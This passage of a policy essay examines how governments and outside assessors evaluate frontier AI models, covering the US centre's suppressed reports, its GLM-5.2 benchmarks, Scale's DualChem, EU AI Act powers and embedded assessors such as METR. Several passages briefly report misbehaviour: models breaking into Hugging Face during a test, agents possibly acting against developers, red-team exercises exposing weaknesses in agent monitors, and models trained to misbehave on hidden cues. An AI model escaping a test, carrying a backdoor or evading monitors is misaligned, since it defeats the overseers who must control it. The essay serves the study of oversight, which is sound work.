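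Transformer also points out that the companies' documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. This doesn't establish that the centre found none, because companies choose what to include and the centre may have shared its findings in confidence. Still, the documents give readers no reason to think the centre contributed anything.

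Fall had been in the job for about three months when the resignation became public on 20 July. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports no stated reason for it. The head of NIST has been acting director of the centre since then.

### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate system for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to develop classified benchmarks and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days.

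A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported, from unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The centre could still test models and share its results within the government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were helping to implement the president's AI policy.

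Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, was the first senator to object publicly. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, he asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre had used its reports to warn American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He supported the NSA's involvement but wanted it to work with the centre. He also noted that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

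In August, Congress also began asking why the reports on some AI systems had stopped, according to ABC News. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request was notable because the centre tests OpenAI's products, though a weak and friendly evaluator might suit the company better than a strong regulator.

Security is a good reason to withhold some details. A report that explains how to make a model write an attack, or which flaws the model found in widely used software, could help criminals. But a score reveals much less than a method does, and the centre's own July report on a Chinese model is the best evidence that it can publish scores safely. That report included Mythos Preview's results on two hacking benchmarks, with the company's outer layer of safeguards switched off. The same numbers would have been no more dangerous in a report on Mythos.

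The White House finished the new voluntary testing framework by its early August deadline, according to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. The public also had no definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure operators, that would get early access to covered models.

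NIST's experience with Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator the NSA designed, supports this criticism. Involving the NSA still has advantages, because it knows more about cyberattacks than NIST does, and a secret benchmark is harder for developers to tune their models to. But the questions can stay secret even if the reviewers are named publicly. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, review the classified standards. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. However, they depend on government sponsors, including some agencies whose work they would review, so they would protect against pressure from industry better than pressure from the NSA.

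On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). A month later, the Associated Press asked the White House about CAISSI. The White House referred to the new force and to a report on risks that the president had commissioned, but did not answer specific questions about the centre.

### What NIST has published since June

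NIST's list of announcements shows that the centre has continued to publish assessments, so the Associated Press story carried by ABC News is too broad in stating that it "has stopped publishing its research". The centre finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the release date as 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported order to stop. The centre published the joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, later that month, and an assessment of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, after 14 August. It also continued to publish guidance for evaluators, including a November draft on measuring uplift.

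NIST's list has no separate assessment of an American model after June, but the imbalance started earlier. The last such report is the 2024 joint test with UK AISI, from before the centre's first change of name. Every model assessment listed since then has been of a Chinese product. A 2025 assessment compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the Chinese models behind in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. The next, in spring 2026, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported. The centre has not published most of its 40 or more assessments.

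Part of this has innocent explanations. Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so the centre can test them without asking and owes the companies no confidentiality. American developers share unreleased models under agreements that may limit what it can say. But readers still see the weaknesses of Chinese models described at length and have to guess how American models would do under equal scrutiny, so the reports as a whole would be misleading even if each one were accurate.

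The reports include some results for American models as comparisons. In the simulated network attack used to test Kimi K3, the leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average, Kimi K3 completed 17 and GLM-5.2 completed 11, according to TechInformed. Later steps were longer and harder, so the true gap is larger than the difference in step counts. The result is flattering to American companies as evidence of capability, but that same capability is alarming to anyone worried about dangerous models. UK AISI's name on the report also makes it more persuasive, since a British institute has less to gain than the centre from making a Chinese model look weak.

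### How the centre tested GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is detailed enough for an outsider to judge the work. The staff downloaded the model's weights and ran them on servers the centre controlled, so Z.ai could not see the questions or change the model during the test. To make sure they had set it up properly, they reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published. They then compared it with other models on nine benchmarks. The table gives six of them, with standard errors:

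| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Mythos Preview (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
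| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics competition) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 95.0 ± 3.5 |

The science and mathematics tests are now too easy to separate these models. On GPQA Diamond, for instance, GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 by half a point, but the standard error of that difference is √(2.0² + 2.0²), or about 2.8 points. The evidence that GLM-5.2 is behind comes from the hacking and software tests. On PortBench it trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 31.

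The centre combined the benchmarks into one number using item response theory, a method from educational testing based on the same formula for ability and difficulty that Keller and colleagues discuss. It fitted the scale to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points better has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance.

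On this scale, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Its hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. A lag of six months is easier for a minister to understand than a difference in points, but a single figure can hide differences between fields, because a model can be up to date in mathematics while lagging in hacking.

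Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The centre found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark the centre wrote and keeps secret. Using a secret benchmark is a strength of the report, though nobody outside can check the questions. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the public SWE-Bench and by 19 points on PortBench. Z.ai tuning its model to public tests could explain the difference between those gaps, but so could chance, given the large uncertainties, or the different skills the two benchmarks test.

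The centre treated the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, fairly in several ways. It used Z.ai's recommended settings, and for mathematics a prompt from Z.ai that raised scores by 5% to 10%. It said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with public weights when it was released. It also reported that none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked the model when it worked as an agent reading emails and documents. Other findings were less favourable. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it did not refuse any of the ten tasks that required building working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

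Computing budget may have affected the comparison. For two of the harder benchmarks, the centre allowed a million "weighted tokens" per task. It counted each token the model wrote in full, each new token it read at 23%, and all the text it read at 2%, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens, read a million new ones and read 20 million in total would use

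300,000 + 0.23 × 1,000,000 + 0.02 × 20,000,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens

so it would still be within the limit. This is a sensible way to reflect cost, but it means that readers cannot directly compare the centre's limits with UK AISI's, which count tokens differently. The centre's report also lacks the curve of scores against budget that UK AISI recommends, so the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models could be wider or narrower with more computing time.

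### A chemistry test from Scale AI

The centre relies on companies to build the instruments for some tests. On 28 October Scale AI, which sells testing services to governments and businesses, released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. It is the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and the centre announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject. Experts compiled the questions, people with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, and Scale tested about 30 leading models.

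The models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best about 67%. With 600 questions, the best score has a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. More worryingly, Scale found that models often recognised that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway. They were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get from a model. DualChem's accuracy score does not measure that, because a model may give a correct answer that a novice cannot use in a laboratory or could have found in a textbook.

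Buying outside expertise makes sense for a centre with so little money. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could build similar tests in any field the government chose and keep the questions from developers. But Scale would know the answers to the government's secret tests while also working for private customers. It also has a commercial interest in the government needing more tests, and its decisions about which answers count as correct or harmful become part of the official measurement.

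Paul Ehrlich had a similar arrangement. Behring made the serum for Ehrlich's antitoxin standard at Hoechst, one of the companies Ehrlich regulated. This worked scientifically because Ehrlich's laboratory could measure the serum itself. The centre could protect itself in the same way if its staff wrote a smaller set of chemistry questions, kept them from Scale, and checked whether they ranked models in the same order as DualChem. It should also keep a complete copy of DualChem and be able to run and score it without Scale's help. Otherwise, Scale could become as hard to replace as the NSA's cryptographers once were at NIST.

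### Proposals in Congress

No law defines the centre's duties, which is one reason the White House could change them so easily. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June 2026, would write the centre's existing functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million, less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget. A House rule prevented the committee from authorising more. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the bill the centre would be able to do what it does now "a little bit better".

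A legal mandate would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit. It would not have saved Burns or the public reports unless it also limited the government's power to dismiss the director and suppress findings. Congress could, for example, require the centre to publish a summary of every completed assessment within a fixed time and explain in general terms why it left anything out. Congress could also give an outside scientific committee the right to see the full assessments. NIST's Visiting Committee already has a legal right to advise the government, and its predecessor used that right to support Astin.

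Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a more ambitious draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the centre, slightly more than UK AISI receives, and move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. The centre would license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI companies. Companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. The draft stalled because most Democrats thought its provision to override state AI laws was too broad.

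Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's job is to promote economic growth. Energy has supercomputers and nuclear weapons experts. But each of these departments has its own interest in the test results, and the War Department, as a military user of AI, was in open conflict with Anthropic. Leaving NIST would also separate the centre from an organisation with more than a century of measurement experience and a long record of publishing face recognition results that name the developers. The committee that reviewed the Bureau of Standards after the battery dispute considered and rejected a similar move.

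By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law. They differ mainly in how far they would go:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
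- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for harm that their models do to others through unintended actions.

Any of these would give an evaluator's findings the legal backing that both the American centre and UK AISI lack. Errors would also matter more if a regulator could block a model, because a company facing a ban would challenge every choice of prompt, budget and scoring rule. If the tests came from a centre whose reports the White House could still withhold, the company's lawyers could easily raise questions about the unpublished results.

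## Access by European law and by assessors inside companies

Some bills in Congress would give American evaluators powers that the European Union's AI Office already has. Under the EU's AI Act, the Office can demand documents from developers, test their models and fine them, but its staff is small. Private assessors have begun to work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has made similar agreements. These assessors see more of a company's work than the Office does, but only for as long as the company lets them.

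### Powers under the AI Act

The Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documents about these models and have a policy on copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, attack it to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

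These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into line. An article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the main powers that the AI Office gained on 2 August 2026:

- Article 91 lets it request documents and information.
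- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access if necessary.
- Article 93 lets it order a company to correct a problem.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

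Like a British testing law, the threat has little force over a model that is not on sale in Europe, such as Mythos 5.1 at its launch, or that its developer uses only internally.

### What the Code of Practice asks of a test

The Act says little about how to run a good evaluation, so in July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The Code sets three standards for evaluations of systemic risk:

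1. **Internal validity.** The result reflects what the test was meant to measure and is free of faults in the method. Evaluators can support this with large enough samples, repeated runs, transcripts they have read, and questions that were not in the training data.
2. **External validity.** The result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Evaluators should record how the test differs from real use.
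3. **Reproducibility.** Someone else who uses the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results.

A test can be reproducible and still fail to predict real-world behaviour. Volkswagen's diesels gave highly reproducible emissions results on rollers, but those results were a very poor guide to emissions on the road.

Under the Code, companies do much of the testing themselves and often must also bring in outside evaluators. Those evaluators are supposed to get "sufficient access, information, time and resources" (quoted in Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Where appropriate, this includes access to internal parts of the model and to versions without safeguards. But the Code does not define "sufficient", so a company and an evaluator who disagree about access could both cite the Code.

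The AI Office therefore mostly checks tests that others have run. It can run its own evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, or when a company's documents do not show whether the company complies.

### The AI Office's first four months

The Office began using its powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a compulsory evaluation, a recall or a fine, so the Office's strongest powers seem untested.

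The Office also needs to hear about problems in time. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who could report things that no test of a finished model would show.

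The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and does no enforcement. The Office has some testing experience from the International Network's hacking tests in 2025, but those were a trial of methods. It has not yet had to defend a result against a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros.

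### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the non-profit METR had started work.

The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as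 customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR published its first major report from inside Anthropic on 5 November. It estimated how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, which nobody could measure by testing a finished model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

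METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, though it considered 1.3 or 3 times plausible. It estimated 1.9 times on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, a much broader scope than the categories it announced in October. The work had begun in August, so the two sides may have agreed the terms before that announcement.

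Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked about the redactions in November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, refused in a letter of 4 December to give the committee the full report. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

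METR did at least list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. It also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

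Companies do not always redact this much. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The subject may explain the difference, because a competitor can learn more from how a company speeds up its research than from how its agents misbehave.

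If the redacted evidence bore on Anthropic's duties under the AI Act, the AI Office could use its legal powers to request it, read it in confidence and say whether it supported METR's conclusions. The public still would not see the evidence, but would no longer have to rely on METR's word alone.

### Other assessors and who pays them

OpenAI announced its own agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Its four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the model goes on sale in the meantime.

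METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outside testers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Both exercises exposed new weaknesses. A state institute with access only to a model could not have done this work.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November report, but it accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so offending a company probably wouldn't threaten its finances. Its social ties to AI companies are a weaker point. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

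Gyges's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR also has no power to punish Anthropic, as a banking authority can punish a bank, and can only publish its findings.

Anthropic has a very different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice UK AISI's budget. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

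More companies will soon need such assessors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment is voluntary. The companies will choose their auditors before minimum standards for their internal controls are set, because those standards are not due until 31 January 2027.

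### Levels of access and their risks

Hurel and colleagues, who wrote their report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, use three levels of access:

- **Level 1 (black box).** The evaluator sends prompts, reads the answers and gets basic documents.
- **Level 2 (grey box).** The evaluator also sees some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and may be able to train it further.
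- **Level 3 (white box).** The evaluator can examine the model's weights, training data and detailed development records.

More access makes for better tests. An evaluator with black-box access can try only a limited number of prompts, and may misjudge why the model answered as it did. But more access also gives a thief or a careless evaluator more to lose. The report's access–risk matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each danger. These are some of the ratings:

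| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

"High" means an attack would be much harder without that access. The ratings are rough judgements based on published research, known incidents and discussions with experts. Google supported the project, which did not cover government evaluators. The "high" in the first row applies mainly to models that are unreleased or have their filters switched off, because anyone can already try to get past the safeguards of a model that is on sale.

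The clearest leak was in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

Many of the remedies are ordinary security practice. Companies can give evaluators only the access a test needs, log what they do and make their passwords expire automatically. They can also keep the weights on machines that do not allow copying. METR's use of Anthropic laptops likewise reduces how much secret material has to leave the company, but it also gives the company control of the equipment its assessors rely on.

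### Testing models or accrediting testers

Governments rarely test every product themselves. Much of the testing of drinking water, steel and toys is done by private laboratories, and accreditation is how a buyer or regulator knows which ones are competent. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, it works roughly like this:

1. The laboratory names the exact tests it wants accreditation for, such as measuring lead in drinking water.
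2. Specialists from an accreditation body examine its staff, equipment, calibrations and uncertainty calculations, and watch it carry out tests.
3. The laboratory takes part in interlaboratory comparisons, often on samples whose values it does not know.
4. The body accredits it for those tests only, returns for regular checks and can suspend it.

The main argument for doing the same with AI is capacity. METR's study of one question at one company took about 28 weeks of one person's work. If the AI Office's 36 evaluators worked 45 weeks a year and did nothing else, they could complete nearly 60 such studies a year. That may be too few, because several companies release new models every few months, each model raises many questions, and the unit has other duties. Private assessors already have the staff and the access, and companies are about to hire more of them.

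The strongest argument against accreditation is that an accreditor needs a settled method to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing". There is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. An accreditation certificate would make auditors' judgements look more reliable than they are.

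Her objection is weaker for narrower tests. The International Network has already published guidance on automated benchmarks, and an accreditor could check whether a laboratory follows it, keeps its questions secret and protects the models it receives. Because accreditation covers named tests, a laboratory could be accredited to run a hacking benchmark without anyone vouching for its opinion on loss of control.

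A state institute could also test laboratories with a model whose faults are known, the equivalent of a sample with a known value. Researchers have trained models to misbehave only in response to a hidden cue. An institute could plant several such faults in a model, send it to each laboratory and count how many each one finds. This would test an evaluator's most important skill, finding faults, though a laboratory that found the planted ones might still miss natural ones.

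Accreditation would not remove the conflict of interest that arises when developers choose and pay their assessors. Europe's car testers had official approval, but carmakers chose and paid them. A state body could instead collect a fee from developers, assign the assessors itself and repeat some of their tests. If it repeated 15% of them, as the EPA does with carmakers' tests, a laboratory that slanted ten reports would have an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of having at least one of them checked. A laboratory that slanted only one important report would have a 15% chance, so the state body should always repeat tests on which a major decision depends.

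NIST already oversees private testers in this way. A company that wants government validation for its encryption software hires an accredited laboratory, and government staff review the results. The library with the broken version of Dual EC passed this process. A laboratory can follow a procedure correctly and still miss a fault that the procedure does not cover.

For now, a state institute has good reason to keep testing the most capable models itself. Some tests need classified knowledge that private laboratories should not have, and the methods for others are still changing too fast to write into an accreditation standard. The institute also needs staff who regularly run difficult tests, or it would soon have nobody who could judge whether a private laboratory had run them well.
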